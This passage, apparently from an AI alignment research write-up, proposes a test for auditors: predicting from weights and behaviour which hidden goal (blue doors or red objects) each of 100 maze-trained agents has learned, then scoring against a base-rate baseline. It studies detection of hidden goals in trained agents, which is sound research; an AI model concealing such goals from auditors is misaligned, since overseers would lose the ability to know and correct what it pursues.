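The red-door mazes would also allow a test without planted goals. Researchers could train 100 agents with different random seeds in mazes where every door is red. An auditor with access only to the weights and the agents' behaviour in those mazes would predict which agents will head for blue doors and which for red objects. The researchers would then put the agents in mazes that contain both and count the correct predictions. If nearly all the agents chose the same goal, always guessing that goal would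 score well, so the auditor would have to beat that score, not just 50%.
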